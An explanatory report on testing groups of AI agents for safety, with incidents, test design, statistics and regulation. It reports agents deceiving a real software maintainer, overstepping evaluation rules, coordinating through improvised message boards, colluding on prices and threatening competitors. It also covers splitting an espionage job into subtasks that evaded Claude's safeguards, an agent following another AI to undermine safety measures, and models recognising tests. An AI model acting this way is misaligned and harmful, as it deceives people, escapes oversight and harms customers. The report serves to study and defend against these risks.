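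Agents in separate runs also made contact. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used them. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol found something that Mythos 5 had left behind. If so, one developer's agent affected another's, but this is the newsletter's guess, not a finding by AISI.

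In AISI's account, a single agent played all the invented people, and most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. The incident involved other agents only through what it left for them to reuse. Anderson cites the incident as a case of agents coordinating while they pressured the maintainer, which is a broader claim than AISI's account supports.

It is unclear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. AISI's analysis so far has found that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed. The security expert Bruce Schneier is not surprised by the deception. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he points out that attackers routinely deceive people,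 so a model given an attacker's task has many examples of deception to draw on.

The table is more informative about correlated failures than the Hugging Face attack because it includes models from different developers. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. But the nine Mythos 5 runs that went out of bounds were not independent failures, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left.

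In AISI's planned single-agent test, an agent working alone tried to deceive a real person without being told to. This was the worst behaviour, and finding it did not require other agents. But a single run could not have shown that other agents would accept an agent's offer to collaborate. AISI learned this because its runs shared access to the public internet, which accidentally turned a set of single-agent tests into a multi-agent one.

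### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In the third incident, people deliberately used agents to cause harm. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's safeguards did not detect the harmful purpose.

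Of these incidents, this one comes closest to joint circumvention. At Hugging Face, most attackers broke the limits of their own task, and their transcripts showed it. By contrast, an agent that completes a harmless-looking subtask may have done nothing that its own guardrail forbids. The incident is weak evidence about correlated failures, because the hackers arranged for the agents to work together. It is also no evidence that the agents made each other less willing to follow rules.

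Testing the agents that carried out the subtasks one by one would probably have missed the problem. If the hackers told the planning agent the real purpose, a tester could have caught the problem by checking whether that agent, on its own, would agree to split up a harmful job. If they hid the purpose, the tester would have needed to examine the subtasks together.

An attacker may not need more than one agent. They could give the same subtasks to one agent in separate sessions, and a monitor that checks each session alone would have the same blind spot. Anderson notes that some stricter classifiers try to block every request in the most dangerous fields, including individual subtasks, but that attackers may still be able to split up tasks in other fields.

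### Will groups of agents become more ambitious?

More speculatively, Anderson also expects rogue groups to pursue more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help, so they have more reason to recruit others. If goals change within the group, the ones that make agents seek influence should spread most. Groups with persistent goals should also be the most likely to survive attempts to shut them down.

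The Hugging Face attack supports only part of this. The agents did look for help when they got stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious. Anderson expects this to change as models improve, since they will then fail at ordinary tasks less often. But even a very capable agent can't complete an impossible task, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, so badly designed tasks could continue to produce such groups.

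He acknowledges that the group's goal of doing well on a test stayed modest. But 66 of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. That could be a small step towards seeking power more generally, or just a sensible way to prepare for the next obstacle.

Anderson also says that the agents created a new message board after OpenAI wiped the old one. OpenAI suggests in its report that training contributed to this. The company trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

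Preventing this through training is difficult because developers want agents that cooperate. Anderson warns that agents trained to defer to a group may abandon their own tasks for its goals, while agents trained to resist others may come into conflict with them or stop accepting correction. Cleaning up the test environment isn't enough either, because OpenAI had trained the internal model while agents were using the earlier board, so the habit of looking for other agents could remain in the model after the messages were gone.

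## How should a multi-agent safety test be designed?

In a planned test, the tester can run the same agents on the same tasks, first separately and then together, changing one thing at a time. OpenAI's and AISI's accidental tests lacked this comparison.

### Setting up the comparison

The tester first decides what the system includes. For the purchasing team, it includes the four agents, their shared folder and messages, the supplier register, the payment software and the human who approves large purchases. A test without the human would miss failures that occur when that person has too much to review. Suppliers are outside the system, so the tester simulates them. In a marketplace with agents from several companies, the tester may also have to simulate the other companies' agents.

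The written rule for the whole team might be that any purchase over €10,000 needs a signature, even if the agents split it into several orders.

Next, the tester chooses which other agents to include:

| Other agents | What they help to reveal |
|---|---|
| Copies of the same model | Shared blind spots and identical choices |
| Other developers' models | Clashing habits, and whether one model's conduct affects another's |
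| Scripted agents | The effect of one particular message |
| Faulty agents | Whether the team contains honest mistakes |
| Hostile agents | Whether the team resists deception |

A scripted agent sends the same message in every run, so the tester can trace a change in behaviour to that message. But a scripted agent doesn't react to what the other agents do, so the test can't show whether a conflict would escalate.

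In the baseline runs, each agent works alone and receives correct versions of the messages its teammates would send. The tester then runs the four agents together on the same cases, so that they receive each other's real messages. If the team breaks its rule more often than the tester would expect from the baseline runs, the agents' interaction has caused the extra violations.

A tester can find out which agent matters by replacing one model at a time and keeping everything else fixed. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* with teams whose members each held private information. Replacing the lead agent changed the team's score considerably, while replacing the specialists helped about as often as it hurt. They couldn't fully separate the models' effects from those of the software running them, because they tested Claude models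 only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. A tester comparing models should therefore run them in the same software where possible.

Replacing one model at a time can miss a bad combination. Suppose the team breaks its rule at these rates:

| | Original payment agent | New payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original vetting agent | 2% | 2% |
| New vetting agent | 2% | 8% |

Either replacement looks harmless by itself, and only a test of both together reveals the problem.

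### Injecting faults

Serious faults may be too rare to study if the tester waits for them to occur. Fault injection means introducing a known error on purpose and following what happens to it. In the purchasing team, the tester could do this in three places:

- At a handoff, the tester deletes the words "estimate only" from a quote before the budget agent reads it.
- In memory, the tester adds a note that a supplier passed its check last month, although it didn't.
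- In a tool, the payment software returns an error without indicating whether the payment went through.

The tester should pair each run that has a fault with a matching run that doesn't. Otherwise, an overpayment that would have happened anyway looks like a result of the fault. The tester should inject the faults separately and then together, since Lia and Dipta found failures that appeared only when several hazards were present.

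Testers can take realistic faults from agents' own records. In one team studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues, only one agent could reach the web. Its usual browsing tool was blocked, so it told the others that it had no access, although it could have used the command line. The team failed the task. A tester could send the same false message to other teams and see whether any agent questions it.

That study's results suggest that many injected falsehoods would get through. In more than 2,500 recorded runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that checked another agent's factual claim against a source, though some redid calculations. Their software recorded what each agent did, so they could compare claims with facts.

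A test that counts objections can record a success even when the agents never correct the error. In one simulated security incident, an analyst agent worked out which machine attackers had compromised and objected when the lead agent isolated a different one. But the analyst still entered the wrong machine in its final report, in the field for the isolated machine.

The runs also have to be long enough for delayed effects to appear. A false note in memory does nothing until an agent reads it, and a chain's error rate can keep rising for many steps. One way to choose the length is to extend a few runs until the number of violations per simulated week stops changing, then make the runs used to measure the violation rate at least that long.

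### Judging the outcome and the conduct

Outcome checks can miss bad conduct. In one negotiation in the private-information study, agents for a customer and a vendor had to settle a dispute over poor service. They filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the problem and scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct.

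Shekkizhar and colleagues scored three things separately: what the software recorded, whether the final document was correct, and how each agent treated the person or company it represented. The last score depends on the agent's role, since keeping its highest acceptable price secret is part of a negotiator's job, but a compliance agent that conceals a breach is failing at its job.

The tester also has to score the group, because the team can overspend while every agent stays within its own limit.

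### Five measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Group violation rate | Share of runs in which the group breaks a rule for the whole system |
| Excess | Group violation rate minus the rate predicted from the agents' separate runs |
| Amplification | Final size of the error divided by the size of the injected fault |
| Share repaired | Share of injected faults whose effects are gone by the end of the run |
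| Time to recovery | Time until the system is back where it would have been without the fault |

To predict the group's rate, suppose each purchasing agent breaks a rule in 0.5 per cent of its separate runs, and any one breach counts as a violation by the team. If the breaches are independent, the predicted rate is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴ = 2.0 per cent.

If the same cases cause several agents to fail, the predicted rate is lower. The most it can be is 4 × 0.5 = 2 per cent, which would happen if no two agents' breaches coincided. So if the team breaks its rules in 4 per cent of runs, correlated failures can't explain the excess. Unless the excess is due to chance, it must come from the agents' effects on each other or from actions that break a rule only in combination.

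The tester can tell these two apart by applying the team's rule to the combined actions from the separate runs. If four agents that never communicated each order a quarter of the same machine, their combined orders already break the rule. A negative excess would mean the agents prevent some of each other's violations.

Average amplification can conceal serious failures. Suppose the tester adds €100 to a quote in 100 runs. The team repairs the error in 60 of them, and in the other 40 the error grows to €250. The average final error is €100, so amplification is 1.0, the same as if the team had left every error unchanged. Also reporting the share of errors repaired would reveal the 40 runs in which the error grew.

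Time to recovery has a similar problem. If those 60 runs recover in two days on average and the others never do, that average describes only the runs that recovered. A better summary is the share of all runs that have recovered by a given day.

### A test plan for the purchasing team

In this plan, each run simulates one month of purchases. The team violates its rules if it makes an unsigned purchase above €10,000, pays a supplier that the vetting agent hasn't checked, or sends money to an account that isn't on file. The separate runs predict a violation rate of 2 per cent, and the company wants to know whether the real rate is 4 per cent.

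The number of runs needed for each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the rates are equal (5 per cent significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80 per cent power). For 2 and 4 per cent, n is about 1,140. That many runs would produce about 23 violations at the lower rate and 46 at the higher one.

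| Stage | Conditions | Runs per condition | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 1 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| All four together | 1 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| Together, with one model replaced | 4 | 1,140 | 4,560 |
| Together, with an injected fault | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Together for a simulated year | 1 | 50 | 50 |

In the first row, one run is all four agents separately doing their parts of the same case. The fault tests can be smaller because every run contains a fault. With 200 faults of one kind, the tester can estimate the share repaired to within about 7 percentage points. The fifty long runs would almost certainly reveal a delayed failure that affects one year in ten, but have only a 39 per cent chance of revealing one that affects one year in a hundred.

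Suppose the team commits 46 violations. Replacing the payment agent reduces this to 24, while replacing any one of the other three agents leaves it between 43 and 49. The company would then have good reason to look at how the payment agent responds to its teammates, even if it did no worse than the others when tested alone.

Making four comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each has a 5 per cent chance of producing one, the probability of at least one could reach nearly 20 per cent. Keeping the overall probability below 5 per cent would require a stricter threshold for each comparison and about 1,620 runs per condition.

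### Choosing which models to combine

The plan becomes much larger if the company is still choosing its models. Suppose it keeps the budget agent fixed and considers ten models for each of the other three roles. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible line-ups, and testing each one with 1,140 runs would take 1.14 million runs.

But 100 line-ups are enough to include every pair of models in every pair of roles. The tester numbers the models from 0 to 9 and lists every combination of a search agent *a* and a vetting agent *b*. The payment agent is the model whose number is the last digit of *a* + *b*. For example, search agent 4 and vetting agent 7 go with payment agent 1. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so each pair appears exactly once. Four roles have 10,000 possible line-ups, and 100 are still enough to cover every pair.

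With 20 runs per line-up, the company could screen all 100 line-ups in 2,000 runs. It might then retest every line-up with three or more violations. A line-up with a true violation rate of 20 per cent has a 79 per cent chance of being retested. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the chance is 0.7 per cent, so the company would expect fewer than one false alarm among 100 such line-ups.

This screening can miss two kinds of problem. Twenty runs are too few to distinguish 4 per cent from 2 per cent, and if a failure requires three particular models, there is only a one-in-ten chance that one of the tested line-ups includes all three. The company can therefore use screening to decide which combinations to avoid, but it still needs to run the full test on the combination it chooses.

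### Which questions existing tests answer

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests which action a model chooses when the result depends on someone else's choice. Its 1,535 two-player games are based on entries in a public catalogue of AI risks. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their development to gain an advantage, without knowing what a rival state will do. The benchmark also includes stag hunts, in which cooperation is best for both sides but risky because the other side may not cooperate.

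Cobben and colleagues counted how often each model chose the action that leads to the highest combined payoff:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 61% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash have the same overall score but fail in different situations. Gemini 3 Flash usually cooperated when it had nothing to gain by betraying the other side, but seldom cooperated when it could gain from betrayal. A tester choosing agents for a marketplace would need the scores for each situation.

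In GT-HarmBench, the models chose once and never exchanged messages, so it can't show whether agents influence each other. It is closer to a single-agent test of a tendency that matters in groups. Its total also includes only the two players' payoffs. If the players were sellers, a secret agreement to keep prices high could give the best total, even though their customers would pay more.

Shekkizhar and colleagues studied what goes wrong when agents represent different people and can't see each other's information. Their 488 scenarios included legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. They derived 20 types of failure from the records. For example, lead agents often contacted a specialist only if the task named the documents the specialist held, even though a directory of the other agents was available. Some reported that a document had not been provided when they had never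 asked the agent that had it.

The study identifies which failures occur, but not how often to expect them. AI agents helped sort the records, and the researchers acknowledge they may have missed other failures. In simulated markets, no model colluded unless its instructions encouraged it, and even then some always refused while others colluded almost every time.

In Vending-Bench Arena, by contrast, models have proposed collusion themselves. The testing company Andon Labs built this contest to study how agents behave in long-running business competition. Each agent manages a simulated vending machine and can email its competitors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which communicated under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude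 Opus 5 made the most money, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that the model invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds.

These contests are long, which gives delayed effects time to appear. In his talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' co-founder Petersson (2026) gave their length as 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks he listed. But long runs are expensive to repeat. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model's headline score on Vending-Bench 2, the version with one business, as an average over five runs. Five runs may be enough to compare earnings, but if none of them contained a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

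The multi-agent tests in system cards mostly measure whether a group of agents gets more work done. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists its multi-agent tests of web research and programming under capabilities. These scores also need checking. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a multi-agent web research score from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent after a better check flagged 11 problems that the agents had solved in unintended ways.

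The Opus 4.8 card also reports one safety finding that involves another AI system. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and AISI tested the model with simulated users and tools. In a light review of the transcripts, they found one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour related to undermining AI safety measures. Opus 4.8 was following another AI system's instructions, so a test in which the only other party was a human user couldn't have produced this case.

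### What happened when Anthropic removed the training behind the misconduct

According to the card, Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without the earlier exercises in business skills and resisting hostile agents, and the model didn't show its predecessor's misconduct in Vending-Bench 2. But it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, so Anderson's account, in which the cartels also disappeared, is too favourable. In one case the model considered whether the arrangement counted as collusion, went ahead, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices. The card doesn't mention cartels, perhaps because it discusses Vending-Bench 2, in which one agent runs a business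 by itself.

The change also cost the model money:

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole drop. On the Max setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, and the software had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 forgot more as a result. The two models may also differ in other ways, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of the training. A controlled test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in that training.

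The improvement didn't carry over to every later model either. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. With so few runs, the true rate in those simulations could be from about 43 to 95 per cent.

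The case supports testing agents in several settings before and after a change in training. Training an agent to resist hostile agents can make it less honest, but removing that training can make it easier for other agents to cheat it. A test that measured only honesty or only resistance to cheating would have made one version look better than it was.

### Do the results carry over to real use?

Simulations leave out parts of the real world. In the Arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest product, so the pressure to agree on prices may differ from a real market. A company can make its test more realistic by using its own past orders, or by letting the agents process new orders while the software blocks the payments. But suppliers won't react to blocked payments, so even this trial can't show how a real dispute would develop. Connecting the agents to the real world would solve that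 problem, but they could then harm real people. After AISI gave its agents internet access, they contacted a real software maintainer.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the reasoning of ten models for signs of such recognition, and it found them in 0.34 per cent of cases. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.8 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.3 per cent of runs in one experiment and 1.2 per cent in another. When AISI asked it directly, it reliably distinguished the evaluations from real use. Even when the synthetic and real tasks were the same, it was right 79 per cent of the time.

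This is hard to correct for, because recognising a test can make an agent behave better or worse. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation, which Andon Labs suggests could help it justify collusion, since no real people would suffer. At other times, it declined to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it. Testers therefore can't assume that agents would behave better, or that they would behave worse, in deployment than in tests.

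Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had more difficulty recognising tests based on real work sessions, which consisted almost entirely of copied material with only a few new turns at the end. Such tests are harder to build for several agents, because once the agents start responding to each other, the run soon departs from the original record. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, and the model's behaviour changed only modestly. That is reassuring for Opus 4.8, but the method requires access to a model's internals, which a company that buys agents from four developers is unlikely to have.

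### Errors by AI graders

A company can't read thousands of transcripts by hand, so it will probably use an AI grader for at least some of them. Even a fairly accurate grader makes small differences harder to detect. If it misses 20 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean runs, true violation rates of 2 and 4 per cent appear as 2.6 and 4.2 per cent. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 2,040 runs per condition instead of 1,140.

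The grader's errors may also differ between conditions. Transcripts of four agents are longer and more confusing than those of one, so a grader could flag more violations in them only because it makes more mistakes. Humans should check a random sample of runs from each condition, including runs the grader marked as clean.

Ordinary software should do the scoring where possible, because it can add up payments and compare account numbers without interpreting anything. But it needs complete records. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that gaps in the logs can make an honest agent appear to have invented an action, so they checked such cases by hand.

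Other judgements, such as whether an agent misled its client, still require a person or a model. Meridian Labs and AISI averaged the scores given by judge models from three developers, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but doesn't remove errors that all three share.

AI can affect a benchmark even before grading. Cobben and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write and filter the scenarios for GT-HarmBench, and GPT-5.1 was also one of the models they tested. Two people then classified 30 of the 1,535 scenarios by type of game and agreed on 26. This supports the claim that the games are recognisable, but the sample is small and the check doesn't show whether the situations are realistic.

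### When the other agents change

A multi-agent test result applies only to the versions of the agents that were tested. Developers withdrew two of the 15 models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their measurements. A company has the same problem when its supplier starts using a new model, and it may not know about the change.

For its own agents, the company can keep the model versions fixed and repeat the test before it updates one. It doesn't have to repeat the whole plan each time, because about 135 runs per condition are enough to detect a rise in the violation rate from 2 to 10 per cent. Smaller increases would probably go unnoticed until the next full test.

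The company can't control which versions of their agents other companies run, but it can test against a range of stand-ins and monitor real interactions for behaviour that never occurred in the tests. Both help, but neither covers a new kind of agent when it first appears.

### When no single agent is to blame

Suppose the company installs the new vetting agent and the new payment agent, and the violation rate is 8 per cent. Restoring either original agent lowers it to 2 per cent. The increase of 6 percentage points comes from the combination of the two new agents, so no further testing will attribute it to one of them. Attributing 6 points to each agent would count the same increase twice, for a total of 12.

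The tester can still find out what would have prevented a failure, for example by restarting the run from a saved point, changing a single message and seeing whether the failure happens again. Agents vary from run to run, so the tester has to repeat this many times for each message. The method also requires records that link each action to the instruction behind it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that final records often lost this link, and they recommend that the communication system track it.

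Knowing what would prevent a failure doesn't settle who should pay for the damage. If restoring either agent or adding a shared spending total would prevent the failure equally well, the companies involved have to decide responsibility by contract or law.

### What such a test would cost

If one simulated month costs €3 to run, the plan for the purchasing team would cost about €24,000, including the year-long runs. Screening 100 line-ups would add €6,000. Fully testing all 1,000 line-ups would cost €3.4 million. These figures exclude the work of building the simulation and checking the grades, which could easily cost more than the runs.

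The company can save money by stopping early once a result is clear, provided it set the stopping rules in advance. Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant difference would push the false-alarm rate well above the planned 5 per cent. The company can also concentrate its runs on the purchases that could do the most damage, then weight the results by how often such purchases occur.

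Even so, very rare failures are expensive to find. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a disastrous payment happens in fewer than one month in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 simulated months without one, which would cost €90,000. For such payments, the money would be better spent on a fixed limit in the payment software. The tester can then check directly whether the agents can get around it.

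## What do regulators and standards bodies ask for, and who could run the tests?

A company may decide not to spend tens of thousands of euros on a test that nobody requires. Voluntary government guidance published in 2026 recommends testing agents together. The main laws that developers of advanced AI must follow in the European Union and the United States apply to each developer's models separately and don't specifically require a test in which agents interact.

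### Guidance that recommends testing agents together

Singapore gives the most direct advice. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to test agents both individually and as a system before deploying them, because several agents can produce behaviour that "cannot be predicted from testing each agent individually". It suggests looking for competitive behaviour and checking what happens to the other agents after an attacker compromises one. IMDA added its discussion of multi-agent risks in the May 2026 version, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

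The framework is a best-practice guide, as the law firm CMS notes in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule. IMDA's testing advice also doesn't specify how many runs to make or what failure rate is acceptable. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a government announcement from MDDI, says IMDA is preparing separate guidelines for testing agents, which may cover some of this.

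In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They recommend varying the "presence or absence of other agents" during an evaluation, which is the basic comparison in a multi-agent test. Their aim is to learn how other agents affect task performance, but a tester could also count rule violations in the same runs. They also recommend multi-agent red teaming, in which testers try to make a group of agents fail. They describe the guidance as general material, not legal advice.

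Some of the agencies' other advice could make companies overconfident. The agencies suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs and letting several agents approve moderate-risk actions, but they don't advise measuring how often those agents fail together. If all the approving agents run on the same model, approval by three of them may be little more reliable than approval by one.

### The "Multi-Agent Stability" principle

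Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) are more specific about who should do the work. Their *Singapore Consensus* sets out research priorities for AI safety, with contributions from more than 100 people in 13 countries. A companion report proposes ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and the sixth is "Multi-Agent Stability". A system has this property if it withstands failures that arise from interaction between agents, such as feedback loops and spreading errors. The principle divides the work as follows:

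- Agent developers set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information. They also work out in advance how errors could spread, accumulate or coincide because of shared components.
- Deployers test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, "even if agents have been individually evaluated as safe for deployment".
- All parties share responsibility for system-wide controls, and for testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

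Tests across deployments can reveal failures that no single company could find. Suppose 200 companies run purchasing agents on the same model, and each finds that its agent misses 5 per cent of forged invoices. If every company used different forgeries, these results can't show whether one convincing forgery would fool a few of the agents or all 200. To find out, somebody would have to try the same forgeries on many companies' agents.

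But the principle doesn't name anyone to organise that test. A company generally doesn't know who else uses the same model. The model's developer and the cloud platforms that host it are better placed to know, but the principle doesn't give either of them a separate task. The principle also isn't binding. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues present the consensus as a scientific document, not a policy one, and describe multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

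### What standards bodies are working on

Standards bodies have begun to describe the problem but haven't agreed on a test. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre, CAISI, treated multi-agent threats as a separate category when they asked the public for information on agent security. NIST plans to continue this work in reports on security controls for AI systems.

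In response to the request for information, OpenAI argued that incidents can result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls", even if no single component has failed. The AI company Perplexity called for research into measuring how agents interact in realistic environments, instead of using fixed sets of test questions. A request for information imposes no duties, so NIST and CAISI haven't required anyone to test for such incidents or do this research.

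In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 has published a research report on agent safety standards. The report, which doesn't bind companies, lists multi-agent threats including false statements that spread between agents, conflicts that leave agents deadlocked, and overloaded resources. TC260 is also developing a *Basic Specification for Agent Safety*, which covers an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. Those are all parts of a single agent, so the specification could leave out interaction between agents.

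Voluntary standards may still matter later. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI models, for example, may be able to rely on international standards to meet some of their commitments. If those standards covered only single agents, companies would have less reason to test multiple agents together.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale risks to the public). The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice describes one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's requirements for these models began on 2 August 2026.

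The chapter covers models rather than complete AI systems, but signatories agree to consider the system architecture and other software into which a model may be integrated, where reasonably foreseeable. The chapter's list of risky model tendencies includes colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them. The code therefore recognises interaction as a source of risk but leaves providers considerable freedom in choosing a test. For example, a provider could study both tendencies by running its own model against scripted agents, without involving another company.

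These duties could expand without a new law. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, so once researchers have established reliable multi-agent tests, a provider may find it harder to justify testing only single agents. Even then, the duties would cover few companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15 providers, and a company that builds a team of purchasing agents from other firms' models would not be among them.

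A separate part of the Act addresses one kind of compounding by requiring measures against feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later operation. The requirement applies to high-risk AI systems that keep learning after release. It could cover a purchasing system that learns from its own inflated spending, if that system counted as high-risk, but it doesn't address loops that run through several companies' systems.

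In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models. Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers there must hire an auditor every year from 2028, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins's *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. This is different from testing whether its models are safe.

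Each large developer in Illinois must also publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover outside evaluations and risks from the developer's internal use of its models, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The summary doesn't mention multi-agent tests, but if a developer promised them in its framework, an auditor could presumably check whether it ran them.

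The attention to internal use is valuable because the Hugging Face attack began during a developer's own evaluation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes two reporting duties. Developers must send Illinois a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports could reveal dangerous interactions between a developer's own agents, but only if the developer recognises the danger.

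The law's definition of catastrophic risk creates another limit. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the developer's model to materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Another company's model could also be involved, since the developer's model only has to contribute. But many small failures might not qualify. If agents overcharged customers by $3 on each of 400 million orders, the damage would be $1.2 billion, and a court would have to decide whether the overcharges counted as a single incident.

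The 2025 versions of two California bills would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' models (SB 813) and created a register of AI auditors (AB 1405). Either bill could have made it easier to find a qualified tester, but certification and registration don't by themselves make developers test their models together.

| Instrument | Does it address interaction between AI systems? | Does it call for a test of interaction? | Is it binding? |
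|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, in the code | No specific test | The Act is, the code isn't |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not in its definition of catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Yes | Recommends one | No |
| Joint cybersecurity guidance | Yes | Recommends one | No |
| "Multi-Agent Stability" principle | Yes | Recommends one | No |
| NIST and CAISI request for information | Yes | No | No |
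| TC260 research report | Yes | No | No |

### Why duties on each developer leave a gap

Suppose a supplier's sales agent runs on one developer's model, and a customer's purchasing agent runs on another's. Each developer tests its own model and finds that it breaks rules in 1 per cent of runs. When the two agents negotiate, they break rules in 8 per cent of runs. Both developers have done what the law asked, but neither has seen most of the violations. The supplier and the customer haven't either, unless they tested the agents together.

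Reid and colleagues wrote their report partly to show policymakers such gaps. They point out that failures between agents can occur outside any single organisation's control, and that no existing actor is responsible for some risks. They don't recommend particular laws.

Regulators could test for correlated failures without connecting any models. They could have every developer run its model on the same cases and report the result of each one, then count the cases that more than one model failed. Compounding faults and joint circumvention of guardrails are harder to detect this way, because they often appear only when agents interact.

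### Have companies or governments tested models together?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. The companies tested each model separately, so the exercise couldn't show how a Claude agent and an OpenAI agent affect each other.

One AI system did interact with the models, but only as a tester. Anthropic's tool Petri uses an agent to set up and run test situations, and other models then score the transcripts. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, testers used Petri in the exercise with OpenAI, and AISI used it in its own work. They consider this an early example of shared infrastructure for testing agents.

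An international network of government AI institutes has also run joint tests. Its 2025 exercise on agents covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Institutes from several countries shared the work, but they too tested each agent separately.

These precedents show that rivals can give each other access to their models and that governments can agree on common test cases. To test models together, they would also have to agree on a shared environment and on who may read the transcripts.

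Google and several Singapore government agencies came closer to testing interaction. They tried out agents that operate a computer, and one of the agents' jobs was to check the safety of other companies' chatbots. The testers examined what would happen if a chatbot gave the agent malicious instructions. IMDA reports that the agent sometimes followed them, but doesn't say how often. The test involved only one agent and one chatbot, so it provides little evidence about larger groups.

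### Who could run the tests?

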